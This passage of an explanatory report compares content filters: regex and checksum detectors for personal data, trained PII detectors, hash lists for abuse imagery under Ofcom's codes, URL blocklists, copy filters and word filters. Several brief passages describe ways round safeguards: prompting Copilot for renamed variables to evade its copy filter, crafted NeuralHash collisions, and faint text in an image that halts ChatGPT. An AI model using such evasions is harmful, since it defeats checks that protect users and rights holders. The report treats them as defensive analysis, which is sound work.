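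| Both of the above | About 200 |
| A remainder-97 check | About 100 |

A card rule that tests both the prefix and the checksum would still raise about 20,000 false alarms a day at a retailer whose systems handle a million random 16-digit order numbers daily. The rule therefore also needs a context word, such as "card", "Visa" or "expires", before it blocks anything. GitHub's 32-bit token checksum would almost certainly reject all of a million random strings. IBAN rules rarely need a context word, because the country code and the length set by each country already exclude nearly every other string.

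A rule that requires a context word misses a card number that someone pastes on its own. An operator can reduce these misses by varying the response with the evidence, for example by masking any number that passes the prefix and Luhn tests but blocking the message only if a context word is present. A number can pass both tests without belonging to a real account, as the test number above does.

### How Presidio combines rules with a name model

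The best-known open-source tool for detecting personal data is Presidio, which Microsoft originally developed. It scans text with a set of recognisers. Some use regexes, plus a checksum test if the identifier includes a checksum. Another uses a trained model from spaCy, a language-processing library, to find names and places from the surrounding words. Each recogniser returns the type of data it found, its position and a confidence score. Presidio discards matches that score below a minimum set by the operator, and a second component replaces the remaining matches with placeholders such as "<PERSON>".

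*Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) describes the recognisers' scores as rule-of-thumb weights, with 0.85 for a regex match and 1.0 if a checksum confirms it. Context words near a match can raise its score. A score of 0.85 does not mean that 85% of such matches are correct, and the true share depends on the traffic. The minimum score also gives less control than a trained classifier's threshold, because many matches share the same few values. When Stantchev raised it from 0.3 to 0.7, F1 fell only from 0.899 to 0.898.

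That test used 2,000 invented records of payments by AI agents, some of which contained personal data. Regexes alone found every email address, IBAN, card number and SSN with no false alarms, but none of the 321 names. Presidio with its name model did equally well on those four types and found 55% of the names. It missed many of the others because they appeared in web addresses, as in "john-smith", without a surrounding sentence. The perfect scores mean little, since the same author chose the patterns and generated the data, which included only 28 card numbers, and IBANs from only two countries. They do show that a regex is exact on the forms its author anticipated, but the regexes missed about a fifth of the phone numbers because they did not allow for international numbers written without separators.

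Yashwant and colleagues got a similar result on 100 invented résumés. Regexes, with a rule that removed the applicant's own name, caught 800 of 900 items and missed only the name of the applicant's reference in each résumé. Presidio caught everything, and so did a design that used fewer resources, with regexes for formatted data and spaCy only for names. The team had again written both the patterns and the text, and had to add a list of exceptions because spaCy labeled the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person.

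The regexes took a median of 0.2 milliseconds per résumé, the faster mixed design took 13.5 and Presidio took 37.6. The language model call that followed took about nine seconds, so speed is a poor reason to prefer rules in a chatbot. Accuracy on formatted data is a better reason, although speed still matters when a filter has to process millions of training documents.

Results are less perfect on text that wasn't written to test a filter. *An Agentic Workflow for Detecting Personally Identifiable Information in Crash Narratives* (2026) applied Presidio to descriptions of road crashes. Presidio scored an F1 of 1.00 on email addresses, and a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.94 on phone numbers. Identifiers that mix letters and digits were much harder to detect, because many harmless codes have the same form. Even after a language model checked the candidates, precision on these identifiers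 was 0.54 and recall was 0.75.

### What careless writing does to each detector

People often write to chatbots without punctuation or capitals. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) tested three detectors on such text: spaCy's name model alone, Presidio, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general language model prompted to list the personal data in each text. For the clean test set, they filled ten templates with invented names and numbers to make 100 well-punctuated texts. The messy set covers seven kinds of text, with eight templates for each. They filled each template ten times, which gave 560 texts containing 2,330 items of personal data.

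| Kind of messy text | Example or description |
|---|---|
| Run-on | No punctuation between a name and an address |
| Conversational | "hey my buddy mike lives in nyc" |
| Ambiguous words | A manager called Alexa, at Amazon |
| Abbreviated | "nm: John" |
| Several types together | An IP address, an SSN and a street address in one line |
| Misspelled | "san franciso" |
| Two languages | "my nombre is Carlos" |

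A detection counted as correct if it overlapped the real item and gave the right type. The next table shows recall. SpaCy's results for people and locations are the same as Presidio's because Presidio uses spaCy to detect both.

| Type | Presidio, clean | Presidio, messy | Qwen, clean | Qwen, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSN | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.2% |
| IP address | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86.3% |
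| Date of birth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.9% |
| Email address | 100% | 95.2% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Phone number | 80.0% | 76.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Card number | 90.0% | 70.0% | 100% | 54.3% |
| Person | 96.7% | 95.1% | 73.3% | 77.7% |
| Location | 72.5% | 45.7% | 93.8% | 47.1% |
| Street address | – | – | 100% | 98.1% |

Presidio found every SSN and IP address in the messy text because a regex doesn't depend on the words around a match. It lost recall where the identifier itself had changed, missing email addresses of the form "eugenewalker at example dot com", phone numbers with an extension, and card numbers with unusual spacing or without the expected separators.

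Qwen did worst on card numbers, largely because it gave them the wrong type. For example, it labelled 4788861015819951 as an SSN. A few lines of code could correct that label, because the number has 16 digits rather than an SSN's nine, starts with a 4 and passes the Luhn check. The mistake would do no harm in a filter that masks every type in the same way, so 54.3% understates how many card numbers such a filter would hide. The mistake matters when the filter logs one type and blocks another. Qwen's 14 unreadable outputs are more serious, because each leaves the filter with no detections for that text.

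Over all types, Qwen had the highest F1 on both sets, at 0.921 on clean text and 0.848 on messy text, compared with 0.818 and 0.762 for Presidio. On messy text, recall was almost the same for Qwen (0.787) and Presidio (0.780), but Qwen's precision was higher, at 0.920 against 0.744. Presidio's precision was lower partly because its date recogniser flagged bare numbers such as 6574, so only about half of the dates of birth it reported in messy text were real. Qwen's overall scores also include street addresses, while Presidio's do not. Qwen's largest advantage was on misspelled text, with an F1 of 0.869 against 0.659.

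Every text in the study is synthetic, in English, and contains personal data, so the results don't measure false alarms in ordinary traffic. Qwen2.5-3B is also a small, dated model with no training for this task, and a current model would probably confuse far fewer card numbers with SSNs. Still, many firms would run small models on their own machines to keep personal data from leaving, and another test found a similar weakness in one. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) compared tools that disguise personal data before a prompt leaves the user's computer. One of them, Hide-and-Seek, uses a local language model to make the replacements, and it left 8 of 33 SSNs and 15 of 63 card numbers exposed. The researchers' own system, which detects each item in a separate step, exposed one SSN and no card numbers.

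### Detectors trained for the task

A model trained specifically to find personal data is a stronger alternative to rules than a prompted chatbot. OpenAI released one, Privacy Filter, in April 2026. It has 1.5 billion parameters, of which it uses 50 million at a time, and can run on a laptop. It labels every word or part of a word in one pass instead of generating an answer. Its eight categories include people, phone numbers, account numbers and secrets. In its announcement, OpenAI argues that rules work for narrow cases but miss subtler personal data and handle context poorly, such as whether an address belongs to a private person or a public body.

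The model card for Privacy Filter (OpenAI, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.960 on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark, with a precision of 0.940 and a recall of 0.980. These figures count labelled pieces of text. F1 is 0.926 if the model must mark the exact start and end of each item. OpenAI also reports a corrected score of 0.974, calculated after a language model reviewed the apparent false alarms and removed those where the benchmark's labels seemed to be missing. OpenAI did not correct for apparent misses, because human reviewers agreed with the language model on only 85% of them.

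In the model card, OpenAI is unusually open about where the model fails. One test used short texts in which a clue to the type of data, such as "my home landline number", came before the item, after it or not at all. Recall was as follows.

| Type | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Account number | 100% | 92% | 80% |
| Phone number | 92% | 57% | 32% |
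| Date | 89% | 50% | 22% |

The model relies on context most when the format of the data is least distinctive. This is sensible for dates, since a date alone identifies nobody, but it is a disadvantage for a phone number pasted on its own, which a regex finds with or without context. However, Privacy Filter found 98% of items in which the writer had replaced the symbols in an email or web address with words, the trick that defeated Presidio's regex. About 44% of what it flagged in that test was wrong.

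OpenAI also lists uncommon names, unfamiliar credential formats and non-English text as weak points, and warns against treating the model as a guarantee of anonymity. An operator might want to change what the model counts as private, since in the announcement's example it masks a product's launch date and a project file number, neither of which is obviously personal. Making that change requires further training.

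Outside tests gave lower scores. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the model on 32 datasets and found an F1 of 0.855 on one set of synthetic personal data, 0.559 on another and 0.464 on medical questions. Presidio, with its default settings, scored 0.431, 0.438 and 0.273 on the same three. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.587 on the 100 sample texts supplied with the model, where dates caused 44.5% of the false alarms.

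Part of this spread comes from disagreement about what to label. The medical dataset labels only data about the person asking the question, so a detector that also masks a relative's name loses precision. The dataset belongs to a collection of medical and legal questions, and when OpenAI trained Privacy Filter on a tenth of the collection's training examples, its F1 rose from 0.545 to 0.962. Uppala's averages by type are more useful for choosing between rules and models. Privacy Filter scored 0.78 on email addresses and 0.76 on phone numbers, but 0.49 on street addresses and 0.40 on names. Fixed formats make detection easier for a trained model too, so it does best on the types for which an operator needs it least.

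Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, describe Cisco's narrower detector, a model with 141 million parameters that finds 12 kinds of identifier, all of them numbers, codes or addresses that rules usually handle. They wrote a detailed definition of each kind and had GPT-5 Mini relabel 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets to match. Under their definition, a number counts as a card number only if the context gives evidence that it is one. This excludes the number in "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111", which a rule that tests only the prefix and Luhn checksum would flag. The definition includes the number in "My credit card number is 1234-5678-9012-3456", even though it fails the checksum.

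Hsu and Berlin deliberately leave checksums out of the model. They argue that ordinary code can apply the rules for a valid number more reliably in a later step, because those rules differ between countries and change over time. An operator might also want to see a number that fails the check, such as a card number with some digits hidden. GLiNER Guard, another trained detector, likewise leaves phone and tax numbers to rules.

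They also measured false alarms on real traffic, which most of these studies did not. They set the threshold for each kind of identifier so that the model wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. At that setting, it found 97.6% of the card numbers in one synthetic benchmark and 99.7% in another. These scores are probably too high, because GPT-5 Mini had labelled the conversations and both benchmarks using the same definitions that the model had learned. On the benchmarks' original labels, recall for card numbers was still 95.5% and 99.6%, but recall for SSNs in the first benchmark fell from 92.3% to 23.7%. Many of that benchmark's original labels mark a string as an identity number although nothing in the sentence suggests that it is one.

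A false positive rate of 0.1% is low for a trained detector but too high for a rare identifier. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a card number, only about 9% of the conversations flagged by a detector with that rate and a recall of 97.6% would contain one. If the false alarms are random 16-digit numbers, a Luhn check on each flagged number removes nine in ten of them and raises precision to about 49%. The checksum is weak by itself, but combining it with the model works much better than using either alone because their errors are mostly unrelated.

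Neither OpenAI nor Cisco compared its model with a checksum rule on card numbers, so the evidence does not show whether the models or the rule would find more card numbers in real conversations. Cisco compared its model only with three other trained models.

### Why every system fails on PIIBench

*PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merged ten public datasets and tested eight detectors on a sample with 3,383 labelled items. Presidio had the highest F1, at only 0.1385. These low scores are mostly due to problems with the benchmark, and similar problems affect other tests.

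The largest group of labels, 873 of the 3,383, marks accounting terms such as revenue and assets in company filings. These are not personal data, and Presidio is not designed to detect them. The merging also put different things under one label. "Credit card" includes security codes and the names of card companies, and "person" includes height and eye colour. Scoring required an exact match on label and boundaries, so a detector got no credit if it found an item but marked one extra word.

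Other results look like errors in the test. Presidio scored 0.13 on email addresses, though it found nearly all of them in every other study described here. Jha's results also list IP addresses and IBANs as types that Presidio does not cover, yet Zafar and Nowaczyk measured perfect recall on IP addresses, and Stantchev did on IBANs. Jha matched each detector's labels to the benchmark's by hand, and a mistake there would turn correct detections into misses.

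Presidio's score of zero on card numbers may have another cause. Some synthetic datasets contain card numbers with invalid checksums. Hsu and Berlin quote one, 6518154446209804, from a later release in the dataset series that supplied two of PIIBench's sources. Its Luhn total is 76, which is not a multiple of 10, so a correct checksum rule rejects it and the benchmark counts a miss. PIIBench's overall scores are not useful for choosing a detector. Anyone who tests a checksum rule on synthetic data should first run the checksum on the labelled numbers.

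### Digits that only look like identifiers

The opposite problem arises where ordinary text is full of numbers. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) studied 1,000 online maths tutoring sessions that researchers wanted to share without exposing the students. The tutoring company had already masked personal data using Presidio and its own rules. Over 99% of the items it had masked as driver's licence numbers were not licence numbers, and many were parts of calculations. A long decimal can look like a licence number, 4/12 like a date, and "500 - 70 - 2000" rather like an SSN.

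To compare detectors, the researchers filled in the masked text with invented replacements and published the transcripts as a benchmark, MathEd-PII. On its 115,620 messages, Presidio had a recall of 0.747 but a precision of only 0.254, for an F1 of 0.379. It reported 3,386 false dates and 344 false driver's licences, though the benchmark contains only three real dates and two real licences. Gemini 3 Pro, a general language model from Google, reached an F1 of 0.821 with a prompt that told it which passages were mathematical, and almost the same score, 0.818, with a plain instruction to find personal data. A language model helped label the benchmark, which may favour language models in this comparison.

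Most of Presidio's disadvantage came from its date and driver's licence recognisers. The published counts imply about 1,485 correct detections and 4,358 false alarms, and these two recognisers produced 3,730 of the false alarms. If the operator had switched both off, precision would have risen from 25% to about 70%, and F1 to about 0.72. Presidio would have lost at most three correct detections, one for each real date in the data, because it had already missed both real licence numbers. A tutoring service has little reason to expect driver's licences in its transcripts.

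Anyone who runs a rule-based filter can make the same adjustment. Each recogniser looks for one type of personal data, so an operator can count its false alarms on a sample of real traffic and then remove it or require a context word. About three quarters of the false alarms that would remain in the tutoring transcripts are names and places. Presidio detects these with a trained model, and no checksum can confirm them.

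## Matching known files, addresses and names against a list

Once someone has confirmed that a photograph is illegal, a filter can recognise it by comparing each new file with a list of confirmed ones. The list is needed because a photograph has no prefix or checksum to test, and no regex can describe what it shows. Operators use the same method for web addresses, passages of text and people's names. It works well unless many things share an entry.

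### Exact and approximate fingerprints

Filters that look for known images usually store a hash of each image instead of the image itself. A cryptographic hash changes completely if the file changes at all. Under SHA-256, a common standard, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Two different files practically never have the same hash, so a match shows that the files are identical. But resizing a photo or saving it again produces a new file with a new hash, and the filter misses it.

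A perceptual hash depends on how the image looks. One of the simplest versions has three steps:

1. Shrink the image to a grid of 8 × 8 grey squares.
2. Calculate the average brightness of the 64 squares.
3. Write 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others.

Compressing or resizing the image changes few of these 64 bits. The filter counts the positions where two hashes differ and reports a match if the count is at or below a threshold. PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ are more elaborate versions of the same idea. The European Commission describes PhotoDNA as the most widely used hashing tool for detecting child sexual abuse.

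A higher threshold finds more altered copies but also causes more collisions, in which two unrelated images match. The table shows how often a random 64-bit hash would match something on a list of a million entries.

| Differing bits allowed | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 18 trillion |
| 5 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 10 | 1 in 100 |

Real images collide more often than this because their hashes are not random, and simple images collide most often. With the method above, any two chessboards photographed from directly overhead can produce the same alternating pattern, whatever their colours. PDQ gives each image a quality score so that operators can exclude images with too little detail.

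### Known and new images of child abuse

Detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the best-known use of hash lists. Analysts at organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in the UK examine reported images and add hashes of the illegal ones to a list. Companies can then search for these images without keeping copies, which would usually be a crime. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and X reported to the European Commission on their scanning in 2021 and 2022, and relied mostly on hash matching.

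A hash list can't detect an image that no analyst has seen, such as a new photograph or nearly anything an image generator produces. Finding these images requires a classifier that judges what they show. An AI developer can still use hash lists to check images that users upload and to clean training data. In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found 3,226 entries suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to more than five billion images that developers had used to train image generators. LAION, the group behind the collection, reissued it in 2024 after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations.

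### Published error rates

Few companies publish error rates for hash matching, and the available figures are hard to compare. Hany Farid, who helped Microsoft develop PhotoDNA, has put its false match rate at about one in 50 billion. In 2021, Apple tested its own perceptual hash, NeuralHash, on 100 million ordinary images and found three false matches with a CSAM list. At NeuralHash's rate, a service that receives a billion images a day would get about 30 false matches a day. If one upload in a million were a known illegal image and the filter found them all, its precision would be about 97%.

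Apple's figure covers only accidental collisions. Within weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and made pairs of different images with the same hash. Someone could use such pairs to get an innocent person flagged. In 2022, after criticism, Apple shelved its plan to scan photos on users' devices, according to Martin (2026) in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*.

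These rates also leave out mistakes in the list. A hash can match perfectly when the original entry was wrong, and only a person who looks at the image will notice. Figures from real use would include such errors, but those figures are scarce. Patrick Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report* quotes the European Commission's 2025 evaluation of voluntary scanning, which said that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate. Breyer, who campaigns against scanning, also says the evaluation found significant error rates. But scanning systems include classifiers as well as hash lists, so this doesn't show how accurate hash matching is.

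### What Ofcom recommends

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has set out in unusual detail how a hash filter should work. It enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which makes platforms responsible for protecting users from illegal content, and publishes codes of practice with recommended measures. Platforms can use other measures as long as they meet their duties under the Act. The codes apply to services where users share content, but anyone building a hash filter for an AI system faces the same choices.

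| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hash matching for known CSAM | In force for some services; extension to more services awaits Parliament |
| Detecting and removing listed web addresses that lead to CSAM | In force |
| Hash matching for intimate images shared without consent | In force since 30 September 2026 |
| Hash matching for terrorism content | Awaits Parliament |
| Detecting CSAM that nobody has previously identified | Awaits Parliament |

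Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on additional safety measures, published on 16 November, announced changes that would require pornography services hosting users' uploads, among others, to consider hash matching for CSAM. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, explains that Parliament has 40 days to object, after which Ofcom issues the measures and they take effect 21 days later. Martin expects them to take effect in February 2027.

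The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) shows that Ofcom put the detection of new material in a separate code, whose draft title includes "unknown content". The division follows from the fact that a list matches only material already on it. Ofcom was cautious about extending detection beyond lists. It told platforms to look for new CSAM only in publicly shared content, and it dropped a proposal for automatic fraud detection because, Martin reports, it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for CSAM images.

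Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on intimate image abuse recommends a hash database at least as good as the one run by StopNCII.org, a service for people who fear that someone will share intimate images of them. According to a comment that Ofcom published, users create the hash on their own device, and the image never leaves it. They can also hash a deepfake, so a hash list can stop an AI-generated image from spreading once the victim has a copy.

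This protects the victim's privacy, but it also allows a hash to join the list without anyone else seeing the image. A mistaken or malicious entry could therefore block a harmless picture. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) deals with this by distinguishing verified hashes, which someone has confirmed as intimate image abuse, from unverified ones. The first time an image matches an unverified hash, the platform should review the image before deciding whether it is illegal. After that, it may remove matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the system. If the platform changes the matching threshold, the next match with an unverified hash counts as a first match again.

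Ofcom recommends perceptual hashes for this measure and allows cryptographic ones for video when the database supports nothing else. It sets no maximum error rate. A platform should balance precision and recall based on how common the abuse is on its service, how many matches are false, and how well its other checks catch the errors. It should record its reasons and review the balance at least every six months. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) adds that looser matching and unverified hashes usually call for more human review. It also tells platforms to examine material the filter missed, such as images users reported, because recall can't be measured from matches alone.

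Ofcom has begun to enforce the measure. By 26 October 2026 it had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Some services had started to adopt StopNCII's system, and others had blocked UK visitors.

Better public accuracy figures may not come soon. Ofcom has a separate power to order a company to use accredited software to find CSAM, even in private messages, and the government's accuracy standards for such software took effect in September. Martin reported in November that Ofcom had announced no accredited tools. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) says that Ofcom favoured accreditation by audit over mandatory independent testing, which would have made it easier to compare tools on the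 same images.

### Lists of harmful web addresses

A list of web addresses can stop a chatbot from giving users a link to a scam, or an agent from opening one. Exact matching would miss many scam links, because one page can have many addresses. For example, a site may show the same page at `example.com/login` and `example.com/login?ref=7`.

Google Safe Browsing, a list of dangerous sites that several web browsers use, deals with this in four steps when the browser keeps a local copy of the list:

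1. The browser converts the address to a standard form.
2. It makes up to 30 shorter versions by removing parts of the site name and path, so that one entry can cover a whole site.
3. It hashes each version with SHA-256 and compares the start of the hash, usually 32 bits, with the stored list.
4. If the start matches, it asks Google for the full hashes and warns the user only if one of them matches too.

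Storing only 32 bits of each hash keeps the list small, but with a million entries, about one in 4,300 harmless versions would match by chance. Checking the full hash removes practically all of these false matches.

Attackers can avoid the list by registering a new address, which takes minutes. They can also hide a listed address behind a link shortener, so an agent's filter should check every address a link redirects to, as well as the one the agent first requested.

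An entry can also be too broad or poorly judged. In December 2008, the IWF listed a Wikipedia article about a 1976 album by the band Scorpions because the album's cover showed a naked child. To block that one article, several UK internet providers sent all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few shared machines. Wikipedia could no longer tell these customers apart, and its controls against vandalism stopped many of them from editing any article. The IWF removed the entry after four days. The addresses had matched correctly, so better matching would not have prevented the problem.

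### Stopping a model from copying known text

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, such as song lyrics or licensed code. A developer can check for this by comparing the output with an index of protected text. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has an optional filter that hides a suggestion if about 150 characters of it match public code on GitHub.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues tested a stricter version in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). Whenever a model was about to complete a run of ten tokens (words or parts of words) that appeared in its training data, the filter made it choose a different token. This stopped exact copying, but the models still produced near-copies with small changes in spacing, spelling or wording. The researchers also got copied code past Copilot's filter by prompting for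 superficial changes, such as different variable names.

If a model changes every tenth word of a 1,000-word article, the result keeps 90% of the original, but a filter that looks for ten matching words in a row will miss it. Requiring only five matching words would catch the copy, but it would also block many common phrases. A better method is to measure what share of the output's short runs of words occur in one protected text. In this example, about half of the five-word runs would still match, far more than in an independent article on the same subject. Like a perceptual hash, this method tolerates small changes and needs a threshold. It still misses a thorough paraphrase or a translation.

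### When a name is the list entry

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". Other names had the same effect, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. OpenAI said one of its tools had mistakenly flagged David Mayer's name, and fixed the problem within days. Several of the other names were still blocked then.

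The evidence points to a pattern rule on ChatGPT's output. Answers broke off mid-sentence, and the same models wrote the names normally through OpenAI's developer interface. Some of the blocks also had plausible reasons. ChatGPT had falsely said that Hood had gone to prison over a bribery scandal he had helped to expose, and Hood had threatened to sue. It had also invented a sexual harassment allegation against Turley. OpenAI did not confirm that these complaints led to the blocks.

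A rule that matches a name applies to everyone who has it. Users trying to work out which David Mayer had caused the block suggested an environmentalist from the Rothschild banking family and a theatre historian. The historian had already suffered from list matching, because US security lists included his name after a wanted Chechen militant used it as an alias. A teacher with a pupil called Brian Hood could not have used ChatGPT to write the class a letter naming every pupil.

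The block also gave outsiders a way to interrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, a prompting specialist, showed that an image containing the name "David Mayer" in faint text could stop a conversation. Anyone could have put a blocked name on a web page to prevent ChatGPT from summarising it.

The rule could have required a second identifying detail, such as Hood's office, near the name. It would then have allowed most statements about other people named Brian Hood, but it would still have blocked accurate statements about the mayor. The harm came from a false claim, which a filter can detect only by checking the sentence's meaning. Because OpenAI did not publish the list or its grounds for adding a name, outsiders cannot tell how many such blocks remain in 2026.

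### Discord's mistaken bans

In July 2026, Discord, a chat platform with more than 200 million monthly users, admitted that it had wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts since May over harmless images. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) describes a user who said Discord had permanently suspended their account for alleged CSAM after they posted a Minecraft screenshot.

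Many users blamed AI. *AI版主出包！Discord坦承審核Bug，大量用戶因無害圖片遭誤封* (楊, 2026) reports that some thought a model had begun treating grids as suspicious because criminals had used them to disguise illegal images. OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also attributes the bans to a fault in an AI moderation system.

GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* quotes a different explanation from Discord. The company's systems check uploads for similarity to known harmful material, which sometimes flags harmless images. A flag is supposed to pause the user's uploads until an employee has reviewed the image. Because of a bug, the system banned the account instead. Employees reviewed and cleared the affected accounts, but the same bug kept the bans in place.

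By this account, list matching produced the false flags and an ordinary software error turned them into lasting bans. Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's chief technology officer, attributed only about 200 bans to grid-like images and about 8,000 to other harmless images. Discord did not name its matching method, which could be a conventional perceptual hash or a fingerprint from a trained model. 楊 notes that Discord has previously described using machine learning to find CSAM, but nothing in Discord's explanation suggests that a classifier judged chessboards abusive.

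The case suggests that the harm from a false match depends on what the system does next. Pausing uploads for an hour is a nuisance, but a ban can take away an account someone needs for work. An operator should therefore test that clearing a user restores access, and count the accounts that remain banned after a reviewer has cleared them. That count should be zero, and at Discord it would have exposed the bug in May. The company says it has restored every account, but Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* reports that users dispute this in a note they added to Discord's post.

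### Conditions for a good list

Each entry on the list should identify only one thing. A cryptographic hash almost always does, while a perceptual hash works well for detailed photographs but poorly for plain ones. A full web address usually identifies one page, although the owner can change its content. A personal name is not specific enough unless the rule also requires another detail about the person.

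The list also needs a source that checks entries before adding them, or a rule that a person reviews the first match. Ofcom recommends that platforms protect their hash databases from tampering, since anyone who can add an entry can block someone else's content.

A matching system needs a way to correct errors, and whoever corrects one has to work out whether the list entry or the match was wrong. If a harmless image has the same cryptographic hash as an entry, the entry is wrong and the platform should try to have it removed. With perceptual matching, the harmless image may only resemble an illegal one that belongs on the list. Ofcom therefore treats a false perceptual match as grounds for removing an entry only if the platform reasonably believes that the two hashes match exactly. Otherwise, removing the entry would let the illegal image through, and the platform should consider a stricter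 matching threshold instead.

Even a well-kept list can match only what someone has already identified. Ofcom asks platforms to add new intimate images to the database as they discover them, which protects people from repeated sharing of an image but not from its first appearance. To block an image the first time it appears, an operator has to use a classifier and accept more false alarms.

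## Filtering words and topics whose harm depends on meaning

A list of forbidden words works like a list of hashes or web addresses, but its entries rarely identify only one thing. Most words have several senses, and people repeat even the most offensive ones in complaints, news reports and court documents. As a result, word filters have blocked harmless text for thirty years. Keyword rules for harmful requests to AI systems have the same weakness, and learned classifiers share it to a surprising extent.

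### The Scunthorpe problem

In April 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped people in Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. According to Tedium (2016), customer support told one resident that AOL now spelled the town "Sconthorpe" for signing in. A spokeswoman confirmed the change to the local newspaper and said AOL was working on a fix.

Engineers call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem. In 2004, Hotmail refused to let Craig Cockburn use his surname and suggested that he replace the first "o" with a zero. He also had trouble with his work email because his job title included "specialist", which contains "Cialis", a drug that spammers advertise. Some filters replaced words instead of blocking them, and turned "classic" into "clbuttic". In October 2026, the game publisher Chaosium said it would rename Shub-Niggurath, a god in its horror games,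 to Shub-Gorath. One of its main reasons was that automatic filters kept flagging the old name as a racial slur.

### Repairing a word filter

A forum might want to block "hoe", an insult for a woman. The simplest rule matches those three letters anywhere in a message. A whole-word rule, written `\bhoe\b` as a regex, matches them only with a word boundary on each side. A third version adds an exception list to the whole-word rule, permitting "Plymouth Hoe" (a seafront landmark in Devon) and "push-pull hoe" (a weeding tool). All three versions ignore capitalization.

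| Message | Insult? | Letters anywhere | Whole word | Whole word with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "new shoes" | No | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| "flights to Phoenix" | No | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| "a walk on Plymouth Hoe" | No | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| "try a push-pull hoe" | No | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| "lend me your hoe" | No | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| "shut up, you hoe" | Yes | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
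| "those girls are hoes" | Yes | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |

Whole-word matching avoids blocking "Scunthorpe", but it misses the insult "hoes" if the list has only the singular. Adding "hoes" to the list would catch the insult but also block "rakes and hoes".

The exception list covers only the phrases that somebody thought to add, so the rule still blocks the gardener who wants to borrow a hoe. If the forum exempts the word altogether, the insult gets through. Context words help less here than with card numbers. "He brought his hoe to the allotment" is about gardening and "He brought his hoe to the party" probably is not, but a rule that relied on such clues would need a list of everything gardeners talk about.

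Facebook made these mistakes with real users. In January 2021 it apologised for muting and banning people who had mentioned Plymouth Hoe. Later that year, NPR's *Facebook Flags Gardening Group For Violating Its Standards* (2021) described how Facebook flagged a recommendation for a push-pull hoe in a New York State gardening group with more than 7,000 members. Facebook also objected to a comment that advised drowning insects in soapy water. According to The Independent, Facebook can close a whole group after repeated violations. The two reports attribute the decisions to "AI" and "algorithms" without specifying whether a word list or a trained model made them, so the case shows that "hoe" is hard to filter but doesn't show which method failed.

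In February 2018, after Google hastily changed its shopping site's search system to hide weapons, searches for Burgundy wine stopped working because "Burgundy" contains "gun". Whole-word matching would have prevented that error. Searches for glue guns and Guns N' Roses also failed, but in those cases the filter had matched a complete word.

Even a filter that could distinguish every sense of a word would sometimes block the wrong text. In 2003, a new spam filter at the British House of Commons blocked emails about the Sexual Offences Bill, which members were debating. The emails used the word "sexual" in its usual sense and were harmless because of their purpose.

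Abbreviations are even riskier to filter than words, because many phrases can share one. In 2024, Facebook hid pages containing "CP" from its search results because some people use the letters to mean child pornography. The letters also stand for cerebral palsy, and CP Teens UK, a charity for teenagers with that condition, lost its page for a year.

### What word lists removed from training data

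Users can complain when a filter removes their messages, but nobody notices when one drops a web page from a training set. The best evidence of what such filters remove comes from C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a large collection of web text that Google researchers made to train language models. They discarded every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally written to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions, where losing a harmless suggestion hardly matters.

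*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) audits both the pages kept in C4 and those discarded from it. The auditors sorted a random sample of 100,000 discarded pages into 50 groups by subject. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the sampled pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

The auditors then tested whether the filter affected some people more than others. It was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or an ethnic group. In a hand-checked sample of discarded pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were inoffensive or not sexual, and several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

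To study dialect, the auditors used a statistical model that estimates which variety of English a text most resembles.

| Variety of English | Share of pages the word list removed |
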